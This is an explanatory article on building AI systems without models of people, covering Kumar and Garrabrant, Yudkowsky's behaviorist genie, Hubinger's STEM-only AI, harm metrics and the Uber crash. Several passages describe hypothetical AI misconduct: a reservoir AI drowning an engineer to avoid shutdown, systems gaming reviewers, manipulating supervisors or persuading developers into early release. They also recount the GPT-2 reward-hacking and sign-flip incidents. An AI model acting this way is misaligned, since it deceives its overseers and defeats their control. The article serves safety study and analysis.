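# Withholding models of people from AI systems, and the harm such systems may fail to see

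## What it means to build an AI without a model of people

In AI safety research, a human model is anything inside an AI system that lets it predict people's bodies, behaviour, beliefs, preferences or judgements. Today's strongest AI systems learn from enormous quantities of human text, so they have many human models. Since the mid-2010s, a few researchers have argued that developers should also try to build a capable system with no human model, or as little of one as possible, referred to here as a blind system. They hope that a system that cannot predict people would struggle to deceive or manipulate them. The main worry is that it also could not foresee when its actions would hurt people.

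### Five kinds of human model

How we weigh the hope against the worry depends a good deal on which knowledge of people we mean. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant used "human models" chiefly for models of what people want, which a system learns from what they say, do or approve of. They also included models of other aspects of human thought and behaviour. This definition is broad, so it helps to separate five kinds of knowledge within it.

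A model of bodies and health predicts what dose of a solvent damages the liver, or how long a person survives in cold water. It doesn't need to represent what anyone thinks. A model of crowds predicts how many passengers will board at eight in the morning, or how traffic spreads when a bridge closes. An engineer can make many such predictions by counting people, without representing anyone's reasons.

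Modeling an individual mind depends on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants and intends. The usual test is a short story. For example, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, Ben moves them to a coat pocket, and the reader is asked where Anna will look first. A reader who answers "the drawer" has distinguished Anna's belief from the facts. Researchers now give such tests to language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), a project that trains language models on the simulated mental states of users, includes tests of whether a model tracks what another agent knows and what that agent will do as a result. High scores should be interpreted with care, because *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) showed that several popular tests can be passed using simple shortcuts.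 On a cleaned set of tests, however, the same study found that training by reward brings out the ability, including on nested questions such as what Anna thinks Ben believes.

Kumar and Garrabrant describe a problem with modeling people's preferences and values. A human model captures what people approve of, or what looks good to them with limited time and information, which is a proxy for what they would want on reflection. Their example is a program that predicts very accurately whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome. It could get every answer right and still miss what the person would have wanted after more thought.

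The remaining kind is the people who train and check the system. They are few, but knowledge of them is unusually sensitive. It includes what the raters reward, which mistakes the reviewers overlook, and what would make an operator shut the system down. Developers commonly refine language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's evaluations or preferences serve as the reward, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. A system trained this way gains whenever it predicts its raters a little better.

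In practice, a system can have one of these kinds of model without another. An epidemic simulator, for example, may model bodies and crowds in detail but have no theory of mind.

### Explicit models, implicit models and the scale between none and many

An explicit human model is one that developers include on purpose, such as a component that predicts which of two answers a user will prefer. An implicit human model is one that the system picks up from its data or its task without anyone intending it. Text about quarrels, contracts and illnesses is easier to predict for a system that has some representation of the people involved, so training on such text favours that representation.

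An AI can also learn about people from the task it is given, though this route is less obvious. Kumar and Garrabrant take the example of designing a mass transit system for a new city. The transit system is meant to serve passengers, so it is hard to state the problem without telling the AI something about them. Even puzzles, which are about as abstract as tasks get, carry a little information about whoever composed them.

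So "none" is better understood as one end of a scale. Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, suggested a scale from 0 to 10 in a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, because he thought people say too many wrong things on this subject when they think in binary terms. Nobody has calibrated the scale, but it is easy to place some systems roughly. A Go program that learns only by playing against itself sits at or very near 0, since it gets almost nothing from people except the rules of the game. A protein-structure predictor, which works out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, might sit at 1 because it covers human proteins but little else about us. A language model trained on human text belongs near 10.

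Shah thought that a system's place on the scale depends mostly on its task, with physics near the bottom and marketing near the top. Garrabrant pressed him on the training signal, and in particular on process feedback, in which people respond to how the system reached a result rather than only to the result. An examiner who comments on every step of the reasoning behind a bridge design shows the system what sort of reasoning she finds sensible, which she would barely reveal by marking only whether the bridge carries its load. Shah accepted the point for physics. He guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten and add about 1 per cent in a marketing system, though he admitted that he had made up the ten.

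Garrabrant's own intuition about what such a scale measures came from mutual information, a quantity from information theory. For a system S and people P it is

I(S; P) = H(S) − H(S | P),

where H(S) is one's uncertainty about the contents of the system and H(S | P) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows everything about the people. If the two have nothing to do with each other, the difference is zero. Garrabrant did not think this would serve as it stands. It is intractable to calculate for a real system, and it also sets too low a bar: a chemistry program shares information with people simply because people consist of chemicals. Someone in the audience proposed conditioning on physics and other background facts B, which gives I(S; P | B) and counts only what the system holds about people beyond that background. That is closer to the idea, though still nothing anyone can read off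 a large neural network.

### Three ways of leaving people out

The most thorough way to build an AI without a model of people is to train it in an environment without them, such as games against itself, a physics simulation, or a world that a program generates from rules rather than from records of human life. Kumar and Garrabrant thought such a system would be significantly less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video.

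Data filtering removes chosen material from ordinary data before training, so that the system never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests this method on knowledge related to biological threats. It compares a language model trained on unfiltered documents with one whose training documents passed through several stages of filters, some of them fixed rules and others trained classifiers. To count as a success, filtering had to leave the model knowing much less about the target and about as much as before about everything else. The more common practice is to teach a finished model to refuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, notes that refusal training leaves a capability in place, whereas filtering aims to stop the model from acquiring it.

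Developers already filter their data for other reasons, but this is different from withholding a model of people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters against sexual content and sensitive personal details. A model trained without a particular woman's address may still predict very well how she would react to an insult.

The remaining method is a rule inside the system against modelling people. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) described the general form, in which an AI does not model some part of reality, or models it only in a restricted way, even if this makes it less accurate. His version for people is the "behaviorist genie". A genie here is an AI that carries out a series of limited orders, and the behaviorists were psychologists who declined to talk about inner mental life. *Behaviorist genie*, his entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, sketches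 two designs. In one, the system detects when a problem might turn into a problem about minds, and then uses only a short list of permitted, deliberately crude models. In the other, the system never improves itself, and its builders know its algorithms and shape its abilities so that it is poor at modelling people from the start. Yudkowsky also considered allowing a somewhat finer model of the programmers' intentions, but one still too crude for manipulating them. He wrote that, as of 2015, nobody had investigated how to keep such a rule in place when the system reflects on it.

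### Influence and harm

Manipulation means influencing people's beliefs or choices in ways they would object to if they understood them. Deception is manipulation that works through false beliefs. Published definitions differ slightly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they withstand the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias. The paper defines deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires only that the influence cause false beliefs systematically and in pursuit of some goal.

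The difference between "deliberately" and "systematically" causing a false belief matters for blind systems. It is hard to see how a system could do so deliberately without some model of the believer, but it could do so systematically merely because outputs that happened to mislead people kept earning a reward.

A world model is the part of a system, explicit or not, that predicts the results of the system's actions. A human model is any part of the world model that covers people. A side effect is a change that the system causes in the world without aiming at it, whether or not it could have foreseen the change.

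Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir, with orders to generate as much power as it can, and some families are camping on the riverbank below. It might drown them on purpose, opening the gates because one of the campers is the engineer who is about to switch it off. It might drown them through indifference, predicting their deaths but opening the gates anyway because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Or it might drown them through ignorance, because its world model contains water, turbines and electricity prices but no campers. The first two kinds of harm require some model of people, so a system without one does harm through ignorance instead.

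*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, draws a similar distinction between misalignment and mistakes. In misalignment, a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, whether on purpose or out of indifference, while in a mistake it does not realise that it is causing harm. The document rates severe harm from mistakes as significantly less likely than severe harm from misalignment or human misuse. That estimate may not apply to a system whose developers deliberately kept it ignorant of people, because withholding human models means accepting more mistakes in the hope of less misalignment.

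### A short history

The idea predates the language models that now make it look so contrary. Yudkowsky had written about the behaviorist genie by 28 December 2015, when he last edited the companion entry that mentions it. In early drafts he called it a Butlerian genie, after the commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against machines in the likeness of a human mind. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on Arbital that it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety.

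In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant called for practical engineering work on safe systems without human models, which they thought almost nobody was doing. In May 2020, Evan Hubinger published an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, including one he called STEM AI, or more plainly, STEM-only AI. Such a system would be trained only on science, engineering and mathematics problems and kept from thinking about anything else, with tools that inspect its internals to check that it does not stray. Garrabrant and Shah held their conversation in February 2021, and the transcript came out that August. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had become that a system that does not think about people at all would be easy to oversee. Shah was a little more interested than before but still would not have put resources into the idea.

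Experiments on withholding knowledge came later and had different origins. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* and separate work by a team at Anthropic examined filtering training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which cites the Anthropic work, filtered individual tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads, rather than whole documents. By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* presented filtering as one of two main ways to build safety into a model through training. These experiments targeted particular subjects, and none tried to remove knowledge of people in general. The filtered models still learned everything else from human text.

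## The case for withholding models of people

Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument for withholding human models was that people who check an AI's work can rely only on their own judgement, so a system that has learned how they judge can win their approval without doing the job well.

### Auditing a system that knows its auditors

*Thoughts on Human Models* develops the argument with the example of a team that has built a very capable AI and wants it to design a mass transit system for a new city. The team is fairly confident, but not certain, that the AI is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, on data from an invented city. They then try some stranger invented cities to test how it performs in conditions unlike its training. The designs look reasonable, and the AI supplies metrics and arguments in their favour. The team must now decide whether to run it on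 the real city's data and build what it proposes.

Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more readily if the AI had no model of people, because it would have little to base them on except what makes a transit system work. An AI with a model of people has also learned what reviewers approve of. Reviewers mostly approve of good designs, but some designs please them and still strand passengers. The reviewers in the sandbox don't catch those designs, because they use the same human judgement that the AI has learned to satisfy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once someone aims at it.

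A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the AI might produce any of 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good, and reviewers would approve 90 of the good ones. If they would also approve 10% of the 900 bad designs, that is 90 bad ones, so half of the designs they would approve are good. Now suppose the AI knows what reviewers like, and 60% of its bad designs look good to them. Reviewers would still approve 90 good designs but also 540 bad ones, so only about 14% of the designs they would approve are good.

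Bayes's rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after review = odds before review × P(looks good | good) / P(looks good | bad).

Before any review, the odds that a design is good are 1 to 9. In the first case, the ratio on the right is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises the odds to even. In the second, it is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises them only to 1 to 6. If 90% of bad designs looked good, the ratio would be 1 and the review would not change the odds.

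Hiring more reviewers helps much less when the AI knows what they like. If a second panel's mistakes were independent of the first's, its approval would raise the chance that a design is good from 50% to 90% when the AI lacks this knowledge, but only from 14% to 20% when the AI has it. Even the smaller gain is an overestimate, because an AI that has learned the weaknesses people share would tend to fool both panels with the same design.

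An AI that understands passengers might design better transit, but its designs would have to be a lot better to make up for the bad ones it makes look good. If 60% of its bad designs looked good, 40% of all its designs would have to be good, up from 10%, for an approved design to be good half the time again. That may not be absurd for a transit system. It is harder to believe for a turbine blade, where knowing about people does little to improve the design but helps the AI just as much to persuade people to approve it.

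Nobody has measured these rates for a very capable system, but a small version of the problem appeared the same year. For OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers trained a language model with 774 million parameters on people's choices among samples of text, including 60,000 comparisons for summaries. They told the labelers who made the comparisons to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. The model learned to copy, and only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, against 96.7% in summaries written by people. The labelers strongly preferred the copied summaries. The researchers disagreed, and suspected that labelers in a hurry were simply selecting summaries that copied.

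The damage was mild, and copying kept the summaries true. The researchers judged 29 out of 30 news summaries accurate. But the training had picked up a habit of the judges that its designers neither intended nor wanted. The judges' scores could not have revealed this, and only the researchers, a second and rather different set of judges, noticed it.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that leaving out human models doesn't entirely remove the problem. When reviewers reject a strange design, engineers change the AI, and over many rounds this favours versions whose faults the reviewers miss. They called this outer-loop optimisation, because the selection takes place between versions of the system instead of inside it. They thought it much weaker than selection inside a system that models its reviewers. A team might go through twenty rounds of audits and repairs, whereas a system with a good model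 of its reviewers could test thousands of designs against that model before showing anyone the first. They compared the system without human models to a student who studied the subject, whose score is good evidence of what she knows, and the system with them to a student who studied past papers, whose score increasingly reflects skill at taking the test.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long research agenda, raises a similar worry about regulators. An independent testing institute could build precise models of people and use them in simulated safety tests of companies' AI systems. The tests would work only while the institute kept the models to itself. If companies obtained or reconstructed them, they could tune a system to pass the tests and leave it unsafe everywhere else. In this case the company games the tests, and the AI need not know about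 it, but the remedy is again to withhold information about the evaluator from whoever is being evaluated. The agenda calls models of human thinking "dual use", meaning useful for safety as well as dangerous, and does not propose giving them up.

### Bugs that draw on knowledge of people

Even a team with a correct theory of how to build safe AI might make a mistake in the code. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested imagining all the systems that a modest error could produce instead of the intended one, every one of which would ideally be safe. They expected errors to change how a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, and they thought faulty behaviour was more dangerous when it depended on human preferences. Their toy example was a plus sign that should have been a minus. A puzzle-solving system with this error would get very good at failing puzzles, while a system whose objective is a detailed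 account of what people want would pursue whatever people most want to avoid.

OpenAI had an accident of this kind during its GPT-2 experiments. The researchers were using people's ratings to train the model to continue a passage of fiction in a chosen style, such as a positive one. While reorganising the code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that kept the model close to natural language. As a result, the training rewarded negative sentiment while the model's English stayed fluent. The instructions had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers, who described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output", were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

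The model could learn from the labelers' ratings what people liked, and therefore also what they disliked. Without that information, the reward could not have steered the model so accurately to the worst text available. But the accident doesn't show that withholding human models is the best remedy. OpenAI proposed a much simpler one, modelled on the Andon cord that lets workers in Toyota's factories stop the line. Any labeler who saw something wrong should be able to halt the training. That would probably have been enough for a model that could only write text, but Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about a system so powerful that nobody would get the chance to stop it.

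Their argument also covers security errors. If an AI knows accurately what people value and cares about those things, someone can threaten them to get what they want from the AI. If an AI cares only about proving theorems, a blackmailer has very little to threaten, and carrying out the threat would not hurt people.

The error they feared most directly was manipulation. They wrote that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change to a system that models people can produce one that manipulates them. Suppose an AI writes progress reports and can predict how its supervisor will react to each of several drafts. To manipulate her, it only has to choose the draft that will get the most convenient reaction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* describes the same step as reverse-engineering. A system with a detailed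 enough model of a person can start from a belief and work out what that person would have to see or hear to adopt it. Even a system that could deceive only its own developers might still persuade them to release it too early.

A good model of human psychology also helps an AI hack into secure systems and hide its intentions, since both depend on guessing which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Experiments are needed to determine how far deception depends on such a model, but the argument from design space assumes only that the model makes deception much easier, which is hard to dispute.

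*Thoughts on Human Models* adds two more speculative risks. One is "mind crime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of morally relevant beings that exist only inside a computation. A very detailed simulation of a suffering person might itself suffer, and a system that models people is more likely to run one. The other is that a system might produce unexpected agents. To predict what a goal-directed reasoner will do, it may search through possible reasoners and end up running one that has its own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant thought modelling people increased this risk only slightly.

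### Physics is easier to tell from people than honesty from manipulation

Garrabrant later argued that a system that never thinks about people is easier to oversee. This argument was missing from the 2019 post, but by 2021 he thought it was the strongest. Suppose an overseer has tools that show roughly what a neural network is thinking about. If the network is supposed to think only about physics, the overseer can follow a simple rule and stop it whenever it thinks about people. Garrabrant guessed that twenty years of serious work might produce tools good enough for this. He saw no hope of tools that could tell whether a superintelligent system thinking about people was doing so legitimately or trying to manipulate them.

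The second task is much harder because the same knowledge of a person can serve good or bad aims. A kind doctor and a swindler may both predict that a patient will panic if she hears the word "cancer" too early in the conversation, and they may even choose the same words. They differ in what they want to happen next, which an inspector would have to find elsewhere in the system, if it is recorded at all. But an inspector who finds a model of the patient in a program for designing magnets can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing the program's goals.

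This changed what Garrabrant meant by saying that modelling people is close to manipulating them. He still thought a system that models people might drift into manipulating them, but he now cared more about whether an overseer could tell the two apart. He roughly compared the tool he had in mind to a check on credit-scoring systems. Developers test whether anyone could work out an applicant's race from the last layer of the network, and train the network until nobody can. He wanted something similar, but much better, for thoughts about people.

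The argument is attractive partly because it requires only that people be absent from the system's thinking and that a tool detect when they appear. The system doesn't have to be too ignorant to deceive anyone. But the argument relies heavily on pessimism about oversight. If tools could eventually separate honest from manipulative thinking, as Shah was more inclined to hope, there would be much less reason to keep people out of the system's thinking.

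Garrabrant also admitted that staying on the safe side of the line has drawbacks. Developers couldn't give such a system process feedback, so it would have to discover for itself how to reason, through something like evolution, and its reasoning might then be so alien that people could not follow it. He regarded this as a different kind of risk from manipulation and did not claim to know which was greater. He thought researchers should work on both, but almost everyone was working on the same one.

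The ban may also need to cover more than models of people. A questioner pointed out that a system that reasons about agents in general might attack whoever is running its sandbox without learning that they are human. Garrabrant agreed that thinking about agents was "already scary", although less so than thinking about people, but he worried that a system might be unable to do anything very powerful without reasoning about agents. A ban on such reasoning would have to cover game theory and probably much of economics, and if his worry is correct, a system that complied might not be worth building.

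### The behaviorist genie

The main safety methods that Kumar and Garrabrant considered in 2019 had human models built into their design. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and in recursive reward modelling people rate the behaviour of AI agents with help from other agents. Kumar and Garrabrant thought some of the technical results might carry over if an algorithm replaced the human judge. They also pointed to work that doesn't depend on human models, including methods for safely interrupting an agent, measuring its side effects and containing it. These methods are useful, but nobody had combined them into a system.

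Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie was an earlier attempt to describe a whole AI with limited models of minds. On Arbital he listed several dangers that this restriction might reduce, including mind crime, the manipulation of programmers, and rapid self-improvement, since an AI with a poor grasp of minds would find it somewhat harder to redesign its own. A more exotic danger was that an AI might model a distant hostile superintelligence, which could then influence the AI through the AI's own predictions. He considered the genie one of very few candidates for a restriction that makes an AI safer without making it useless, since it could still be extremely good at understanding material objects and technology. In 2021, he still thought one would want an AI that was better than people at engineering and worse than people at modelling and manipulating them, if such a thing was possible.

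The more ambitious of his two designs has daunting requirements. It needs what he called a nonperson predicate, a test that certifies that a given computation is not a person. The test would have to cover every hypothesis that the AI might consider, leave no loopholes, and still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to think at all. Any two of these requirements are easy to satisfy. A test that rejects everything, for instance, covers every hypothesis and has no loopholes, but would leave the AI unable to think. The AI would also need a similar test for its own subprograms and for any changes it made to itself.

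The permitted human models would have to be clearly safe, and the AI would have to notice reliably whenever it was trying to model a person. Arbital extends this to anything that people partly affect, which is the most troublesome requirement. The level of a reservoir depends on when people take showers, and the carbon dioxide in the air depends on what they drive. The AI would constantly have to consult its short list of crude models to predict such quantities. Yudkowsky noted that leaving out distant civilisations should be easier, because nobody has observed aliens and omitting them shouldn't disrupt the rest of the AI's model of the world.

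In the more modest design, where the AI does not improve itself, people could approve each new subject before the AI was allowed to model it, and never approve psychology. Yudkowsky thought this might mostly keep the AI from modeling people, as long as it never bypassed the list of approved subjects, even by accident, and its monitors stayed vigilant. He imagined an AI that requested approval for a new subject involving people once a second. Somebody would then have to check 86,400 requests a day by hand.

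The genie would still need most of the rest of AI safety, including corrigibility, which means letting people correct or switch off the system. Christiano thought this defeated the purpose. He commented on Arbital that he found it hard to imagine developers who had more or less solved the problem of controlling an AI but would be in trouble if it started thinking about people. He thought this would be a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause disaster one way or another.

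This objection is serious if the genie is meant as a complete solution, but weaker if it is meant as a precaution. A developer who is only 80% sure of having solved control has reason to care about what happens in the remaining 20%, and Yudkowsky had claimed only that the restriction might make a safe system significantly easier to build. But the precaution would take a lot of work, because it has many requirements of its own and several of them are unsolved problems.

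### STEM-only AI

Hubinger's STEM-only AI is simpler because its developers wouldn't need a list of permitted human models. Training only on technical problems wouldn't encourage the system to form any. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) judged this plan and ten others by the same four criteria.

Hubinger began with outer alignment, which concerns whether people would be happy with a system that perfectly pursued the goal it was trained on. STEM-only AI probably fails this test, because nearly any goal, including proving theorems, is easier to achieve with more computers and energy. A system that pursued such a goal without limit would come into conflict with people who use those resources, even if it didn't dislike people or know they existed. Hubinger thought the plan might still be safe overall if developers could, in practice, prevent the system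 from developing this unlimited pursuit.

That depends on inner alignment, which concerns whether training produces a system that pursues the intended goal or some other goal that also scored well. The hope is that a system that never considers anything outside science and mathematics will never think of taking over the computers. Hubinger pointed out that such a system might design a second system as a tool for solving its permitted problems, and that the second system might think about people. Inspectors could examine the first system thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

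He saw two ways to close the gap. Developers could try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or they could make sure that any such search was myopic, meaning that the system judges each answer by a fixed standard and ignores the answer's effects on the world. He thought that leaving out people might make either condition easier to enforce, because a system that models agents is more likely to become one. He did not say that anyone knew how to enforce them.

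The remaining criteria concern whether developers would choose to build such a system. The system is training competitive if a leading group of developers could train it without losing their lead. Hubinger thought this would depend on how hard scientific problems turned out to be for machine learning compared with language or robotics. By 2020 there had been significant progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but he had no assurance that it would continue. Language models' later success doesn't resolve the question, because they learned much of their mathematics from text in which people explain it to one another.

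Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work that people want from advanced AI. A system without models of people couldn't teach a class, run a company or negotiate a contract. Still, Hubinger thought that scientific work alone, such as curing major diseases or developing nanotechnology, could be worth more than anything another form of advanced AI would produce. The system might also give its owners a decisive lead over everyone else, which could give them time to make other kinds of AI safe.

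Hubinger's most damaging criticism was that STEM-only AI can't help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people want. Of his eleven proposals, it was the only one with this defect. Its safety comes from never modeling people, and work on aligning an AI with people requires modeling them. Hubinger feared that the system might therefore make the world more dangerous, for example by inventing faster chips that made powerful AI much easier for everyone to build but no safer. A year earlier, Kumar and Garrabrant had similarly conceded that even with a system that was superb at proving theorems or building things atom by atom, it isn't obvious how to reach a good future.

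Hubinger suggested concentrating the system on technology that might help with alignment indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation, which means making a working copy of a human brain in a computer. He was unsure whether this was possible or would help. Garrabrant had a similar idea in 2021 and, as a concrete example, offered a plan he called silly: turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent a way of scanning brains, and run a vast tree of simulated people who consult one another on hard questions. The system that knows nothing about people would handle only the computing and the scanning. The simulated people would already have the necessary knowledge of human values.

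Garrabrant knew that this approach would work only if three things were true: it is possible to build an AI that does excellent science without modelling people, doing without those models makes the AI safer, and science alone is enough to save the world. He gave the last only a small chance. But he wasn't satisfied with any of the alternatives, and he thought the combination was still likely enough to deserve a lot of attention.

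## The objection that a system blind to people will hurt them by accident

A system blind to people still affects those who use the medicines, buildings or machines it designs. The main objection to withholding human models is that such a system would sometimes hurt these people without being able to tell. Some tasks carry much more of this risk than others, but the harm arises in much the same way.

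### How a goal that leaves people out comes to hurt them

Accidental harm begins when designers write down a goal that covers only part of what they care about. The system then searches for the most efficient way to reach that goal. If using up something the designers forgot to mention makes the goal easier to reach, the system will use it up, because the goal gives that thing no value. This harms the people who needed it.

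Suppose a controller sets the supply of fresh air in an office building, f, anywhere between 0 and 10. Running the system costs 10 + 2f an hour, and the controller's goal is to minimize this cost. Because the goal doesn't include people's need to breathe, the controller sets f to 0, which costs 10 an hour instead of the 30 that full ventilation would cost. The controller is working correctly, since 0 is the‌ right answer to the problem its designers gave it.

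To see what the people in the building lose, add an invented cost of ½(10 − f)² an hour for headaches, mistakes and illness. The full cost is then

10 + 2f + ½(10 − f)²,

which is lowest at f = 8, where it comes to 28. At f = 0 it is 60. The controller has saved 20 compared with full ventilation, and the people inside have lost 50.

If fresh air cost 0.02 a unit instead of 2, the controller would still shut it off completely, even though this would save only 0.2 an hour. A cruder controller might never find such a small saving. So the objection becomes more serious as systems become more capable, because a better optimiser finds more of the things its designers left out.

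Once somebody complains, the engineers can add a rule that f must never fall below 6. The controller will then run at exactly 6, which brings the full cost down to 30. But the rule fixes only that omission. It specifies how much air to bring in but not where to get it, so if the cheapest intake is beside a loading bay where lorries leave their engines running, the controller will draw all six units from there.

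In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that explicit goals usually leave out things people care about. This is one reason researchers have moved towards indirect goals, which leave the machine to work out much of what people want. A system blind to people can't do that, so somebody has to translate the task into terms that don't refer to people before giving it to the system. Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how to automate this translation without modelling people.

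### Knowing about people and caring about them

Giving the controller a model of people would let it predict the headaches, but it would act on that prediction only if its goal included avoiding them. In the table below, a system "cares" about people if its goal includes avoiding harm to them. The table shows the settings the controller would choose without a minimum-air rule.

| | Cares about people | Does not care about people |
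|---|---|---|
| **Models people** | Predicts the headaches and pays for air (f = 8) | Predicts the headaches and shuts off the air anyway (f = 0) |
| **Does not model people** | Would pay to prevent headaches but predicts none (f = 0) | Neither predicts headaches nor counts them (f = 0) |

Knowledge of people is therefore necessary for taking care of them, but not sufficient. A system without this knowledge can still be harmless, through luck or because somebody wrote a good rule, but it can't detect on its own that a plan is about to hurt someone.

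Blindness costs nothing here if the system would not have cared about people anyway, and it may even help, because a system that understands the building manager could also persuade her that the air is fine. Let M be the extra hourly cost of that sort of manipulation, and p the chance that developers succeed in making the system care. With a model of people, the expected cost is

28p + (60 + M)(1 − p),

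against 60 for the blind system. If p is 0.8, the blind system is the better choice only when M is above 128. Now apply the minimum-air rule to both systems. The blind one costs 30, the one that knows but doesn't care costs 30 + M, and the blind one is better as soon as M is above 8. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the change is general. The better the rules that designers can write in advance, the less a system loses by knowing nothing about people.

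### What a system needs in order to measure harm

Penalizing harm requires a definition of it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes one that a computer can calculate, based on the idea from moral philosophy that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. In the paper's example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but doctors prefer the first because the second kills some patients who would have lived untreated.

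For an action a in circumstances x with outcome y, Richens and colleagues define the harm as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

ā is a default action, such as giving no treatment, and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced. P is the probability that the default would have produced y*, given what actually happened. U measures how good an outcome is by the person's own preferences. The "max" sets the harm to zero when the default would have been no better, so that one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss.

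If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the first treatment has an expected harm of 0. The second kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. But it also saves the lives of 40% of all patients, compared with 30% for the first treatment. The survival rates are therefore equal, and anyone who looks only at them will be indifferent between the two treatments.

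Richens and colleagues proved that this is a general problem for what they call factual objectives, which score an action using only the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Standard machine learning uses objectives of this kind. The theorem assumes that the person's preferences depend on outcomes as well as on the choice of action, for the default and at least two alternatives. Under that assumption, for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make it favour a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another would serve the person at least as well and do less harm. Retraining the system after the change doesn't help.

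Drug trials show why. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment, 80% recover on a new drug, and the rest die. If the 20% who die on the drug would have died anyway, its harm is 0. If they would all have recovered without it, its harm is 0.2. The trial would produce the same figures either way, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it. Suppose an older drug has the same recovery rate and a known harm of 0.1. The new drug is less harmful than the older one in the first case and more harmful in the second, but a factual objective has to rank the two drugs the same way in both.

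General caution does not solve this problem. In another example from the same paper, Alice has put $80 into an investment with an expected return of $100, and her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalizes variable returns never makes the trade, however large the penalty. If the penalty is more than modest, the assistant cancels the investment and gives Alice back her $80, because its objective doesn't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway.

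The remedy is to subtract the expected harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the expected benefit to the person. Richens and colleagues tried this on a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, which predicts how much each daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg. With λ set at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the most effective dose, small improvements in symptoms brought large increases in harm. Somewhat lower doses could halve the expected harm while losing only 0.2% of the effect, or cut it by 90% while losing only 2%.

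"Harm" in this illustration means only that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. If the drug also causes weight gain, the calculation doesn't include it, just as the ventilation controller doesn't account for breathing.

The theorem also proves only that a dangerous change exists, not that one is likely. Calculating harm requires, among other things, a sensible default and a causal model of how the outcomes come about, with no important variable left unobserved. Richens and colleagues acknowledged that nobody is likely to have such a model in a complex setting, and suggested using an upper limit on the harm instead. In the trial above, that limit is 0.2, the smaller of the recovery rate without the drug and the death rate with it.

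To calculate harm to a patient with the formula, a system needs some model of her body and some measure of what is good for her. It does not need theory of mind, and the aripiprazole model has none. A sophisticated understanding of people would not be enough by itself. An assistant that trains on feedback from patients and doctors may learn a lot about both, but its objective is still factual, so the theorem also applies to it.

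### Two accidents on the road

Nobody has released a powerful blind system and counted the injuries. The nearest evidence comes from self-driving cars whose models of people had gaps.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, records second by second what the software did. The software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other", and predicted where most of them would go partly from a goal typical of their class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing. It could still infer from the woman's speed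 that she was crossing, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

Uber's software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the next lane. It registered that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because the company was concerned about false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

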